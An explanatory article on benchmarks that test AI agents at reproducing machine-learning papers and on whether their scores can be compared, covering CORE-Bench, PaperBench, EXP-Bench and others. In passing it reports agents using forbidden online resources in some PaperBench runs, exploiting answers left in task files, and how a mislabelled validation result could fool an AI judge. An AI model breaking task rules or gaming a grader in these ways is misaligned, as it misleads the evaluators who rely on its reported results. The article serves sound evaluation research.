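# Benchmarks for AI Agents That Reproduce Machine-Learning Papers, and Whether Their Scores Can Be Compared

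## What it means to reproduce a result and when two results are comparable

A paper-reproduction benchmark tests whether an AI agent can obtain the results of published machine-learning papers again. The agent receives each paper, sometimes with its released code and data. The people who run the benchmark grade each attempt and combine the grades across many papers into a score. Several such benchmarks have appeared since 2024, and AI companies and academic groups use them to estimate how much AI research a machine can already do. Whether two scores can be compared depends on how each was measured, including how the result in the original paper was measured.

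### The parts of a reported result

In machine learning, a program called a model learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020), an experiment most often consists of training a model to make predictions from observed data. An invented paper, for example, might propose a new way to train an image classifier, a model that sorts photographs into categories, and report an accuracy of 79.4%.

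That number comes from a method, for example a new rule for adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that training changes). It also depends on the training configuration, which includes how large each adjustment is, how often the model goes through the examples, and how many examples count towards one adjustment. Researchers call these settings hyperparameters and choose them by hand or by search. They also choose a data split, which divides the photographs into a training set, a validation set for comparing settings, and a test set that they should leave alone until the end. The validation and test sets are "held out", meaning that the model does not train on them. The metric here is accuracy, the share of test photographs that the model puts in the right category. If the test set has 5,000 photographs, 79.4% is 3,970 correct answers.

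The evaluation protocol is every setting that affects this last measurement. It includes the split, the cropping and resizing of the photographs, the code that computes the metric, the number of training runs averaged, and the choice of checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). It also includes which held-out examples the model processes together in a validation batch. Two teams can use the same method and hyperparameters and still get different accuracies because they crop the photographs differently. Some of these settings are given in the paper, some appear only in the code, and some aren't recorded anywhere.

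### Rerunning, reimplementing and a muddle of words

Reproducing a result means obtaining it again, by any route. One route is to rerun the authors' released code, and another is to reimplement the method by writing new code from the paper. Which routes are possible depends largely on the paper's artifacts, which are the code, data and trained weights released with it.

A rerun shows whether a paper's artifacts produce the reported number, but if a bug in the code makes the result look better than it should, the rerun will have the same error. A reimplementation shows whether the paper's text is detailed enough to reproduce the result without the original code. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) argues that a sound and complete paper should pass this harder test, since failure may mean that the method is poorly explained or that the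 description doesn't match the code.

The literature has no settled terms for any of this. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) traces part of the confusion to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who used "reproducing" to mean running the same software on the same data, a task whose outcome a clerk could judge. He used "replicating" to mean writing new software from the description. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, originally used the two words the other way round, following definitions from measurement science. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that it then swapped them to agree with other fields. The same word can therefore have opposite meanings on ACM badges from April 2020 and June 2020.

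Machine-learning researchers mostly ignore the distinction. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch et al., 2024) reviewed 101 papers and found that authors used the terms interchangeably, though the review itself distinguishes them. Benchmark builders add their own uses. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) uses "replication" for an agent rebuilding a paper from scratch and "reproduce" for running the agent's finished code on a fresh machine.

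| Who | Running the authors' code | Writing new code |
|---|---|---|
| Claerbout | reproduce | replicate |
| ACM, badges up to May 14, 2020 | replicate | reproduce |
| ACM, later badges | reproduce | replicate |
| Raff and colleagues | reproducibility | replicability |
| Starace and colleagues | not allowed | replicate |

So the verb in a benchmark's description settles very little. A reader has to check what the agent received.

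### How often people succeed

Much of what is known about how people reproduced papers before agents comes from one person's notes. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the authors' code. Raff later reviewed these attempts and found that 162 (63.5%) had succeeded.

A paper counted as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up in Raff's own code. For a speed-up of several hundred times, the same order of magnitude was enough, and a ranking against other algorithms had to show about 90% agreement. As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the printed ones. That last rule is generous, since 71.5% would pass as a reproduction of the invented paper's 79.4%.

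Raff kept no record of why attempts failed, and listed the causes from memory: ambiguous notation, missing steps, equations given without their derivatives, and hyperparameters or other "minor" details that made a big difference. Raff rarely suspected that a result was outright false. For 50 papers, Raff emailed the authors, and 22 of 26 attempts succeeded when someone replied, compared with 1 of 24 when no one did. The authors probably had details that the papers left out, although a reply may also have encouraged Raff to keep trying. All of this evidence comes from a single reproducer, and many of the attempts were for a library of common algorithms that lecture notes already explained.

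A second team, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), did use the original materials. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, they picked 30 highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the remaining 22. They reproduced half of these at least in part. The rate was 86% for studies that shared both code and data, and 33% for those that shared only data. The problems they logged included unshared hyperparameters (six cases), datasets that did not match the version online (five), and no description of the data split (four). Good documentation of the data correlated with success, but good documentation of the code did not, provided the code was available.

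Raff's 63.5% and the 33% from Gundersen and colleagues aren't comparable, even though both describe work without the authors' code. Raff could return to a paper for years (the longest effort took four and a half, on and off) and could ask the authors for help, while Gundersen and colleagues had a week's working time and contacted nobody. They also chose different papers and counted success differently. These differences may explain the entire gap between the two rates, and nothing in either study rules that out.

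Conditions have improved since those papers came out. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. From this they estimated how many papers a reader could reproduce, by applying the two success rates from the 22-paper study. For 2024 the sum is roughly

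0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%,

where 0.27 is the share of papers with open data but no open code, and papers on private data add nothing. The same sum for 2014 gives 28%. The direction seems safe. The levels are much shakier, because the 86% is six papers out of seven and the 33% is five out of fifteen, and nobody in this study tried to reproduce anything.

### Why AI developers test agents on this

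An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the output goes back to the model, until the agent stops or hits a limit. The harness, often called a scaffold, is the software around the model: the loop, the prompts, the tools and the limits. A leaderboard ranks agents by their benchmark scores. Its rows often list only the model, but the score depends on both the model and the harness. For this reason, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran four models in the same plain harness in *RECLAIM*, a benchmark of 100 papers. They argue that a heavily engineered harness would favour the models it was tuned on.

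Paper reproduction appeals to AI developers as a test because it involves much of a researcher's ordinary work, such as installing software, debugging and running experiments, and because the results can be checked against published ones. It also matters for safety, because AI systems that could do AI research unaided might build their own successors, and developers want warning of that. Starace and colleagues proposed their benchmark as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's framework covers this risk under "AI Self-Improvement", and the company's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three GPT-5.6 models below the "High" threshold in that category.

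Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, treats reproducing existing research as a prerequisite for doing original research. It cites progress on CORE-Bench, on which agents rerun the code behind published papers. The success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the ceiling fifteen months later.

How much this reveals about research ability is debatable. In a reproduction task, somebody else has already chosen the question, designed the experiment and found that it works. Anthropic reports that its model Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still lags well behind them in choosing goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which agents carry out well-defined tasks and people judge which ideas and results to pursue. A high reproduction score is good evidence that an agent can carry out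 such tasks but weak evidence that it can make such judgements. It is still some evidence, because an agent that cannot tell whether its own number matches a published one is unlikely to judge new results well.

### Two comparisons

The invented paper reports an accuracy of 79.4% for its classifier. That figure, with its configuration, is the target result, the one number that the agent has to reach in the benchmark. An agent trains the classifier and measures 79.1%, which amounts to 15 fewer correct classifications on the 5,000 test photographs. If the paper's figure is the average of three training runs that scored 79.0%, 79.4% and 79.8%, the agent's single run falls within their range. The agent has succeeded if the benchmark's tolerance is one percentage point, meaning that a reproduced number counts when it is within one point of the target.

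In a variant of this example, the agent saves twenty checkpoints during training, measures each on the validation set, and reports the best score, which is still 79.1%. The paper's figure was measured on the test set, where the same checkpoint gets only 76.8%. Picking the highest of twenty noisy measurements pushes the reported figure up. The agent has not reproduced the result, even though 79.1% is within tolerance.

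Another agent might build the method correctly but fail because it shrinks the photographs too far before testing and measures 76.8%. A wider tolerance would pass this agent, but it would also pass many that got the method wrong. A tolerance only makes sense if the agent's number and the paper's number measure the same quantity. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore have their grader, a language model, check the final number and also the protocol and split the agent used.

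The other comparison is between agents. Suppose one agent reproduces 40 of a benchmark's 100 papers and a second reproduces 46. The second agent may be better, or its harness may have allowed 24 hours per paper while the first agent's allowed only eight. It may also have had the papers' original code, or a more lenient judge (a language model that grades an agent's work). Any of these differences could account for the six extra papers. Benchmarks don't always rule them out. Starace and colleagues, for example, don't restrict running time or computing power, but encourage researchers to report what they used.

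Equal harnesses would not be enough to make the two agents' scores comparable either, because each success is a judge's decision that an agent's number matched a paper's. If the second agent's judge did not check which data split the agent had measured on, a few of the 46 successes may be validation-set matches like the one above, which a stricter judge would have rejected.

If two agents were evaluated differently, anyone with the budget can run both again with the same harness and judge. The paper's number is harder to correct for. The researchers measured it once, perhaps years ago, and if they left out part of the protocol and released neither code nor weights, nobody can measure their model again in the same way as the agent's. The only options are to guess the missing settings or ask the researchers, who may not reply.

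## How much of the original work the agent is given

Benchmarks differ widely in how much of the original work they give the agent, and what they leave out largely determines which skill a task tests. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) supplies working code. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoExperiment, a benchmark that supplies code with some functions deleted. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes the scripts for an experiment and also withholds the paper. PaperBench goes furthest, giving the agent the paper but requiring it to write all the code.

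| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers in the output |
| CORE-Bench Medium | Code, data, and a file that sets up the software | Run the code as instructed, then find the answers |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Code, data, and the authors' README (a file of instructions) | Install the software, work out the right command, run it, then find the answers |
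| AutoExperiment | The paper without its results, code with functions missing, and the commands to run | Write the missing functions and run the experiments |
| EXP-Bench | A research question, an outline of the method, and code with scripts missing | Design, write and run the experiment, then draw a conclusion |
| PaperBench | The paper | Write and run everything |

### Running code that works

CORE-Bench (September 2024) draws on 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences. All the code comes from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish "capsules" that hold their code, data and software environment. Siegel and colleagues ran the capsules and wrote 181 questions about their output. One asks for the test accuracy of a neural network after its tenth pass through the training data, and another for a correlation in a plot about indoor air quality. An agent solves a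 task only if it answers every question about that paper correctly, and each task has at least one question that an agent can't answer by guessing.

Every paper appears at all three levels with the same questions, which makes 270 tasks. A drop in score between levels should therefore come mainly from the agent receiving less. The best agent in 2024 used CORE-Agent, a harness that Siegel and colleagues adapted to the benchmark and ran with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It scored 60% on Easy and 21% on Hard. So it often failed to find a number in output it already had, and its score fell another 39 points when it also had to install and run the code.

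Agents have since closed this gap. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports results on CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected version of the Hard level. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, and GPT-5.4 at its "high" reasoning setting solved 38 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness. Some other pairings of model and harness did far worse.

The original Hard level needed correcting because agents were given more information in some tasks than the builders intended. Nadgir and colleagues went through the logs of strong agents and found 15 errors, such as wrong reference answers and unsolvable tasks, as well as shortcuts in 20 of the 45 test tasks. They looked in particular for answers that an earlier run had left in the capsule's files. An agent that reads such a file gets credit for a Hard task after doing only an Easy one. Few people could have noticed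 the shortcuts in 2024, because agents then seldom got far enough to find them.

Some code gives a slightly different number each time, for instance because training starts from random weights. This affects 17 of the 181 questions. Siegel and colleagues ran every capsule three times and accept an agent's answer if it lies within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. For results that follow a bell curve, the usual formula is

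mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation, and t is a constant that depends on n (4.30 for three runs). The invented paper's three runs scored 79.0%, 79.4% and 79.8%, so the mean is 79.4 and s is 0.4. The interval then runs from 77.4% to 81.4%. An agent that measured 79.1% would pass, and one that measured 76.8% would fail. The interval stretches five standard deviations to either side, which is a lot, because three runs are a poor guide to how much the results vary.

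This interval is centred on the output of the code, which may differ from the value in the paper. If the paper's value were 79.4% but its released code consistently gave 75%, an agent would have to report 75% to solve the task. Siegel and colleagues chose this because they wanted to measure whether agents can run a paper's code, rather than whether the paper is correct. The choice helps comparability because the agent's number and the reference come from the same metric code and data split.

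### Filling in missing functions

Kim and colleagues wanted a benchmark with adjustable difficulty. They took the code for four machine-learning papers and picked out 85 functions, averaging 26 lines, that the experiments need to run. For each task, they blank out one or more of these functions. The agent gets the rest of the code in a working software environment, so it can skip most of the installation work that makes CORE-Bench Hard difficult. It has 30 minutes and one dollar of model use to write the missing functions, run the experiments and report the numbers.

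In their tests, from June 2025, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and passed 36.5% of the 85 tasks with one function missing. With two functions missing it passed 9.6%. GPT-4o fell from 35.3% to 8.5%, and with five functions missing most models passed almost nothing. (For two or more functions, Kim and colleagues sampled at most 100 of the possible combinations.)

They call the drop from one function to two precipitous, but much of it is simple arithmetic. If an agent gets any one function right 36.5% of the time, and the functions don't affect each other, it will get two right

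0.365 × 0.365 ≈ 13%

of the time. The measured 9.6% is not far below that. Some of the remaining difference may come from the tests. A task with one function missing has about six experiments on average and a task with two has almost nine, and a single mismatch fails the whole task. So the curve is weak evidence that agents lose their grip on a project as more of it disappears, although it does show how quickly small failure rates add up when everything has to be right.

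When Kim and colleagues hid the paper from the agent, GPT-4o still passed 34.1% of the one-function tasks, almost the same as with the paper. They found that the agent could often infer a missing function from the code around it. The model may also have seen the code in training, since all of it is public. With four functions missing, the agent without the paper failed every task. The one-function version therefore mostly tests whether an agent can read code, and the ability to turn a paper's description into a program starts to matter only when more functions are missing.

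AutoExperiment counts an answer as correct if it is within 5% of what the complete code produces. The 5% is relative, so if the complete code produces 79.4%, the agent may report anything from 75.4% to 83.4%. The agent that measured 76.8% would pass here but fail under the CORE-Bench rule.

The reference can also differ from the published result, because Kim and colleagues shortened the training in some experiments to save time. They checked this on 92 attempts, and about 96% of those that passed the short version also passed the full one. This supports using the short version to test the code, but not treating its output as the paper's target result.

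### A question instead of a paper

EXP-Bench, from May 2025, is much larger, with 461 tasks from 51 papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The agent starts with a research question and a short description of the method. It must decide what to vary and hold constant, write the scripts missing from the code, run them and answer the question. It may not open the paper or recover the missing scripts from the code's version history. A judge checks the agent's logs for violations of these rules and for made-up data.

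The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, then compares the agent's design, code and conclusion with a reference solution. Kon and colleagues had extracted these solutions from the papers and their code, mostly with language models, and people checked the results. Finally, the team ran the code from some of the attempts.

The top-ranked agent was o3-mini in OpenHands, an open-source coding harness. On average it met 18.4% of the design criteria and 20.3% of the implementation criteria, and scored 21.0% for its conclusions. It got everything right in only 1.4% of tasks, or 0.5% if the code also had to run. The second-ranked agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same harness, scored higher on implementation (35.0%) but got everything right with working code in only 0.4% of tasks. Kon and colleagues ran the code from 420 of o3-mini's attempts and 235 of Claude's. If the final percentages refer to those attempts,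 o3-mini had two complete successes and Claude had one, which is too few to rank them.

These models and the ones that Kim and colleagues tested are long out of date, so neither set of scores shows what agents can do now. The task designs are less dated. EXP-Bench tests planning, which the other two benchmarks barely test because their agents run experiments that the authors had already designed. Planning has more than one right answer, so a sensible experiment can lose marks for differing from the authors', even though Kon and colleagues add some details, such as hyperparameters, to the instructions.

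Getting a right answer in EXP-Bench is also less strict than matching a target result. Suppose the question is whether the invented paper's classifier beats an older one. An agent could correctly reach the paper's conclusion that it does, even if the accuracy it measured was five points away from the published figure.

### Papers whose code does not run

All three of these benchmarks consist mainly of papers whose code works. Siegel and colleagues started with 5,090 capsules and kept 90. Among other things, the code had to finish within 45 minutes, start with a fairly simple command, give nearly the same results each time and run on the researchers' own computers. Kim and colleagues chose papers that other teams had already reproduced for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which volunteers reproduce recent papers, and then kept only those with well-documented code. The repositories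 they link to seem, from their names, to belong to those teams rather than to the original authors. If so, the teams had already solved the problems that an agent would normally meet. Kon and colleagues favoured papers with many citations and popular code, and ran the scripts to check whether the output agreed with the paper.

Choosing papers this way saves time, because it can take hours to find out whether a single paper's code works, and a team can't easily check a hundred from scratch. Working code also lets the builders produce a new reference result under the exact settings the agent will use.

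The resulting selection effect means that the scores describe only the kind of paper that was included, and many papers would not qualify. Siegel and colleagues collected surveys of papers that had released code and data. In the largest, which covered several fields, reproduction failed in 1,480 of 2,000 cases. For machine learning, they looked at the 2022 round of the reproducibility challenge, where volunteers fully reproduced 18 of 28 such papers. The volunteers could not fully reproduce six of the 28 even after talking to the authors.

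Suppose an agent succeeds with 97% of papers like those 18. Its success rate over the whole group of 28 would be about 62% if it never repaired the code of the other ten papers, and about 98% if it always did. Adding more tasks to a benchmark made only of papers whose code already works can't narrow this range.

CORE-Bench also can't show whether an agent would recognise a paper that doesn't reproduce. Every task has a correct answer to find, so an agent never has to decide whether a failure is its own fault or the authors'. Siegel and colleagues saw no need to include irreproducible papers because they were testing the ability to run code, which is reasonable for that purpose. But they also suggest that journal editors and conference organisers could use such agents to check submissions. The exclusion is not reasonable for that use, because editors would mostly want to know which papers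 fail.

Nadgir and colleagues tested agents outside the benchmark by asking people to reproduce 20 papers in machine learning and social science, with or without an agent's help, in at most three hours. People with an agent always finished and took less than half as long, while a fifth of the sessions without one ran out of time. This is encouraging, but the study is small, and the people using agents could catch their mistakes. The team also built 19 tasks, mostly from other fields such as physics and engineering. Two of the 12 agents they tried solved all of them, which makes it less likely that agents had merely adapted to the original fields. The new tasks still don't test agents on broken code, because each one also needs a known answer.

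### Tasks that ask the agent to beat the authors

Some similar-looking benchmarks start from a published paper's code but leave out the paper's own contribution, and the agent's goal is to outdo it. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses five papers from 2025, with 39 sub-tasks in total. It keeps the datasets, evaluation scripts and baselines (the older methods each paper compared its own with), but removes the new method. It also blocks online access to the paper. The agent has to devise its own method that beats the baselines.

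Before testing any agents, Garikaparthi and colleagues put the original papers' methods back into their setup and got close to the published scores. This check shows that the setup measures results in much the same way as the papers did.

An agent with GPT-5 beat the strongest baseline in one of 15 runs. In that run, on a paper about explaining predictions from time series, the agent's average score also beat the original paper's, but it did better on only one of the two versions of the metric. It scored 0.589 on the first, against the paper's 0.463, and 0.525 on the second, against the paper's 0.602.

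In a side experiment, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the original paper's main idea, which brings the task much closer to a reimplementation. On a paper about image classifiers that learn new categories over time, the agent implemented the method faithfully but reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 88.0% in the original paper and 86.8% for the baseline. On another paper, a key component of the agent's program never produced any data. The researchers conclude that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than finding one. Their materials-science task is partial evidence against this, since the hint raised the agent's result from 49% of the original paper's score, in its best run without the hint, to 83%. There were so few runs that either interpretation could be wrong.

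*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) sets a harder version of this test. It has 48 tasks from across computer science, including nine in machine learning and six in the systems that run it. In all but one, the researchers deleted a paper's contribution from its code and kept the deleted part as a private reference. The agent has five hours and no internet access. It can submit up to 100 versions on some tasks but only three on others, and it gets a score for each on a set of development workloads. It then chooses a final version, which passes only if it beats the original authors' code on every metric in every test, including tests the agent has never seen.

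Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, passed 28 of the 48 tasks, with one run per task. On 16 of the tasks, all 12 agents failed. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that by early December the leaderboard had grown to 20 models, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon next at 26 passes each. Argon had passed fewer than half of the tasks in October.

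A pass here doesn't mean the agent has reproduced the paper, and in some tasks a perfect reproduction would fail. SVG-EAR, one of the papers, describes a faster way to generate video. To pass, an agent's version must take at most 0.96 times as long as the original code, with almost the same image quality. An agent that rebuilt the deleted code line for line would fail because its version would take just as long as the original. GPT-6 Astra's version kept the original design, generated every clip faster than the original code, and came closer on average to the output of the full, slow computation. It still failed because the image quality of two clips was outside the limits.

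An agent can also pass with a method that has little to do with the paper's. Another task concerns private lookups, which let a user read a database entry without revealing to the server which one. In the paper's method, each reply carries many correction values, but the user needs only one. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced them all with two checksums, a technique from disk storage, and cut the size of a lookup by 27%. This improves on published work and is arguably more impressive than a reproduction, but it provides no evidence that the paper's method gives the reported results. Only running the original code could provide that, and Mang and colleagues had to run it anyway to set the passing threshold.

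A winning method may lack something the original had. Claude Opus 5.5 passed a task about a circuit that decides which data packet a network device sends next. Its circuit was faster than the original at every size tested, but it can't handle queues as large as those the original was designed for. It also used far more hardware than the other passing design that kept the original memory layout.

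## Scoring by rubric and AI judge in PaperBench

OpenAI released PaperBench in April 2025. A program can mark an agent's answers in CORE-Bench, but in PaperBench the agent submits a whole software project, and two good projects for the same paper may share no code. Starace and colleagues therefore divided each paper into between 69 and 1,963 small requirements and had a language model check each project against every requirement for its paper.

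### From paper to submission

All 20 papers were selected for a talk or a "spotlight" at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Starace and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen out papers that needed several machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants. They also dropped papers with too little detail to reproduce. They then contacted 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. The resulting papers are probably easier to reproduce than most, since Raff had far more success reproducing papers whose authors replied.

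The agent receives the paper and an addendum in which the authors fill in missing details and say which parts it can skip. Experiments that appear only in a paper's appendix don't count. The agent may browse the web but may not use the authors' code or any other online reproduction of the paper, which are blacklisted. It doesn't see the requirements, so it has to work out from the paper what matters. In the 2025 tests, it had up to 12 hours, one A10 GPU (a modest chip for AI research) and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models.

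The agent's submission is a repository, a folder of code with a record of changes. It must contain a script called reproduce.sh that runs all the experiments. Starace and colleagues copy the repository to a fresh machine and run the script there. To check results, the judge looks only at files that this run created or changed, so an agent gets no credit for a table of numbers it saved earlier.

PaperBench allowed each submission's script 12 hours to run, but the average run took 5.5 minutes. Few of the papers' experiments could finish that quickly, so most submissions probably attempted only a small part of the work.

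### From leaves to a score

A PaperBench rubric is a weighted tree of requirements. The top requirement is to reproduce the paper's core contributions. It branches into the individual contributions, which divide again until an expert can check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The judge marks each of these final requirements, called leaves, as a pass or a fail. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, of three types. The examples come from a paper on predicting what a language model will forget.

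| Leaf type | Number | What the judge decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | 3,674 | Whether the code correctly implements something | Code that generates a model's predictions on a test set and scores them |
| Execution | 4,076 | Whether reproduce.sh successfully ran a step | The script tested one forecasting method in every setup and recorded the scores |
| Result Match | 566 | Whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper | Removing one term from the method lowers the average score in every setup |

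The last example requires a trend rather than a particular number. The agent's instructions also allow a reasonable margin of error, so passing a result leaf is often easier than reaching a target result.

The score of a branch is the weighted mean of the scores directly below it:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where each s is the score of a leaf or smaller branch (1 for a passed leaf, 0 for a failed one) and each w is its weight. The rubric's writers chose the weights by hand to reflect importance rather than difficulty. Applying the formula from the leaves upwards gives the paper's score, and the benchmark score is the plain average over the 20 papers. A leaf in a short rubric therefore counts for much more than one in a long rubric. The average leaf of the 69-leaf paper moves the benchmark score 28 times as much as the average leaf of the 1,963-leaf paper.

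Suppose the rubric for the invented paper on classifying photographs has a method branch of weight 2 and a results branch of weight 1. The method branch has three equally weighted code leaves, for the network, the new training rule and the resizing of the test photographs. The agent gets the first two right but shrinks the photographs too far. In the results branch, a leaf of weight 1 requires the script to run the test and record an accuracy, which it does. A leaf of weight 3 requires an accuracy close to 79.4%, and the agent fails it with 76.8%. The scores are

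method: (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.667

results: (1 × 1 + 3 × 0) / (1 + 3) = 0.25

total: (2 × 0.667 + 1 × 0.25) / (2 + 1) = 0.528.

So the agent gets more than half marks without reaching the paper's main number. It also loses marks twice for one mistake, because the bad resizing fails a code leaf worth 22 points and also makes the accuracy leaf, worth 25, fail. The formula doesn't account for this. Starace and colleagues list the leaves roughly in order of dependence, but the rubric doesn't record which leaves depend on which. They suggest adding that in future.

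A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the fresh run and grades only the Code Development leaves. In the example, this removes the results branch, and the same submission scores 0.667. The gap can be larger in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same harness.

Across o1's attempts, the Code-Dev and full scores had a correlation of 0.48, so the Code-Dev score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the full score. Starace and colleagues call this correlation weak and recommend Code-Dev only as a rough preliminary indication. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) cuts the test down further. It evaluates executable knowledge graphs, a method for supplying agents with technical knowledge, on a "lite" subset of the Code-Dev papers and limits some agents to one hour.

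### The judge and its errors

Grading one submission by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues wrote SimpleJudge, a program that has a language model grade each leaf separately. The model receives the paper, the addendum, the requirement, some related requirements and the relevant files. If the submission is too long, the model first ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ones. It then describes what would satisfy the requirement, compares this with the files, and scores the leaf 0 or 1.

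PaperBench tests its AI judge on JudgeEval, a set of partial reproductions of five papers that people had graded on each leaf of the rubric. The measure is F1, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of deserved passes that it awarded. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 and cost about $66 per paper. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, so PaperBench uses o3-mini. It estimates the cost of an expert's time at about $1,200 per paper.

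o3-mini also had an accuracy of 0.83, so it disagreed with the human graders on about one leaf in six. Some of these errors average out. If a rubric has 400 equal leaves and the judge errs independently on 17% of them, chance typically moves the paper's score by

√(0.17 × 0.83 / 400) ≈ 1.9 percentage points,

and it moves an average over 20 such papers by less than half a point. In a small or lopsided rubric, a single error can matter much more. If the judge wrongly passed the accuracy leaf in the example above, the score would jump from 0.528 to 0.778.

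Errors that don't cancel are a bigger problem. Suppose a submission deserves 20%, and the judge is wrong about 17% of the good leaves and 17% of the bad ones. It will report

0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17 ≈ 30%.

By the same calculation, a submission that deserves 80% gets about 70%. The judge would then rank the two submissions correctly but shrink the gap between them from 60 points to 40.

The real judge can't have made errors at this rate on poor submissions. One agent in the 2025 tests averaged only 2.6%, and a judge that passed 17% of bad leaves would have given it at least 17%. The error rate must therefore vary with the submission, and is probably highest for code that looks right but has a subtle fault. Because of this variation, the judge's average error rate isn't enough to correct a PaperBench score.

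o3-mini's F1 also varied by leaf type, from 0.94 on result leaves to 0.82 on execution leaves and 0.72 on code leaves. This is a weakness for Code-Dev scores, which are based on code leaves alone.

JudgeEval treats the human grades as correct, which may slightly understate the judge's accuracy. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on designing software specifications, two people graded the same 852 items and agreed on 89.6%. A single language-model judgement agreed with a person 89.9% of the time. If people grading PaperBench submissions disagree as often, some of o3-mini's apparent errors are human errors. The specifications may well be easier to grade than research code, though.

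When the judge grades a result leaf, it sees the documentation, reproduce.sh, the log and the output files, but none of the other source code. This matters for comparability because an agent that measured its accuracy on the validation set and labelled it "test accuracy" could pass. A code leaf about the data split might catch the error, but failing that leaf wouldn't cancel the pass on the result. Starace and colleagues recommend testing judges with deliberately deceptive submissions, but had not yet done so.

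### What agents and people scored in 2025

The main tests used a simple harness called BasicAgent, with three runs per paper and o3-mini as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) scored highest, at 21.0%, followed by o1 at 13.2%. The other four models scored 6.0% or less. The scores changed considerably when the team altered the harness. These models are now long out of date.

The team also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. Three people tried each of four papers, and after a week only the person with the most progress on each paper continued. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%. In an extended run with a harness that didn't let it stop early, o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. It was ahead at first but improved little after the first hour, and the people had overtaken it after about 24 hours.

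This comparison favours the people somewhat, because their score is the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average of three. The people could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so 41.4% doesn't measure unaided human ability.

The scores by leaf type show where the points came from (in percent):

| April 2025, full PaperBench | Code | Execution | Results | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
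| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), BasicAgent, 20 papers | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 21.0 |
| o1, BasicAgent, 20 papers | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Best human attempts, 3 papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 | 41.4 |

Claude matched almost none of the papers' results. It reached 21.0% overall only because code leaves carry somewhat more than half of the total weight, going by these figures. Even the experts earned less than a tenth of the credit for results. Most of their overall score of 41.4% was for code, so it does not mean that they reproduced two-fifths of the findings.

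Scores also varied a good deal between repeated runs. On a paper about adapting image classifiers, o1 scored 44.8%, 22.9% and 9.8% in three attempts with the same harness. Starace and colleagues therefore recommend several runs per paper.

PaperBench searched the agents' logs for blacklisted addresses and checked any matches by hand. It found that an agent had used a forbidden resource in 10 of 646 runs, and set those scores to zero. The results tables show six such runs for Gemini 2.0 Flash, three for DeepSeek-R1 and one for GPT-4o. The search could miss a copy of the code at an address that wasn't on the list, and it can't detect code that a model remembers from training.

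### Credit without a matching result

One objection to PaperBench is that an agent can earn a respectable score without reproducing anything, and the table shows that this happens. Starace and colleagues accept that reproduction means matching the results, and that a rubric could consist only of result leaves. They added the other leaf types so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. This was a good reason in 2025, when no agent in the main tests scored above 1% on result leaves, and a benchmark based only on those could hardly have distinguished between the agents.

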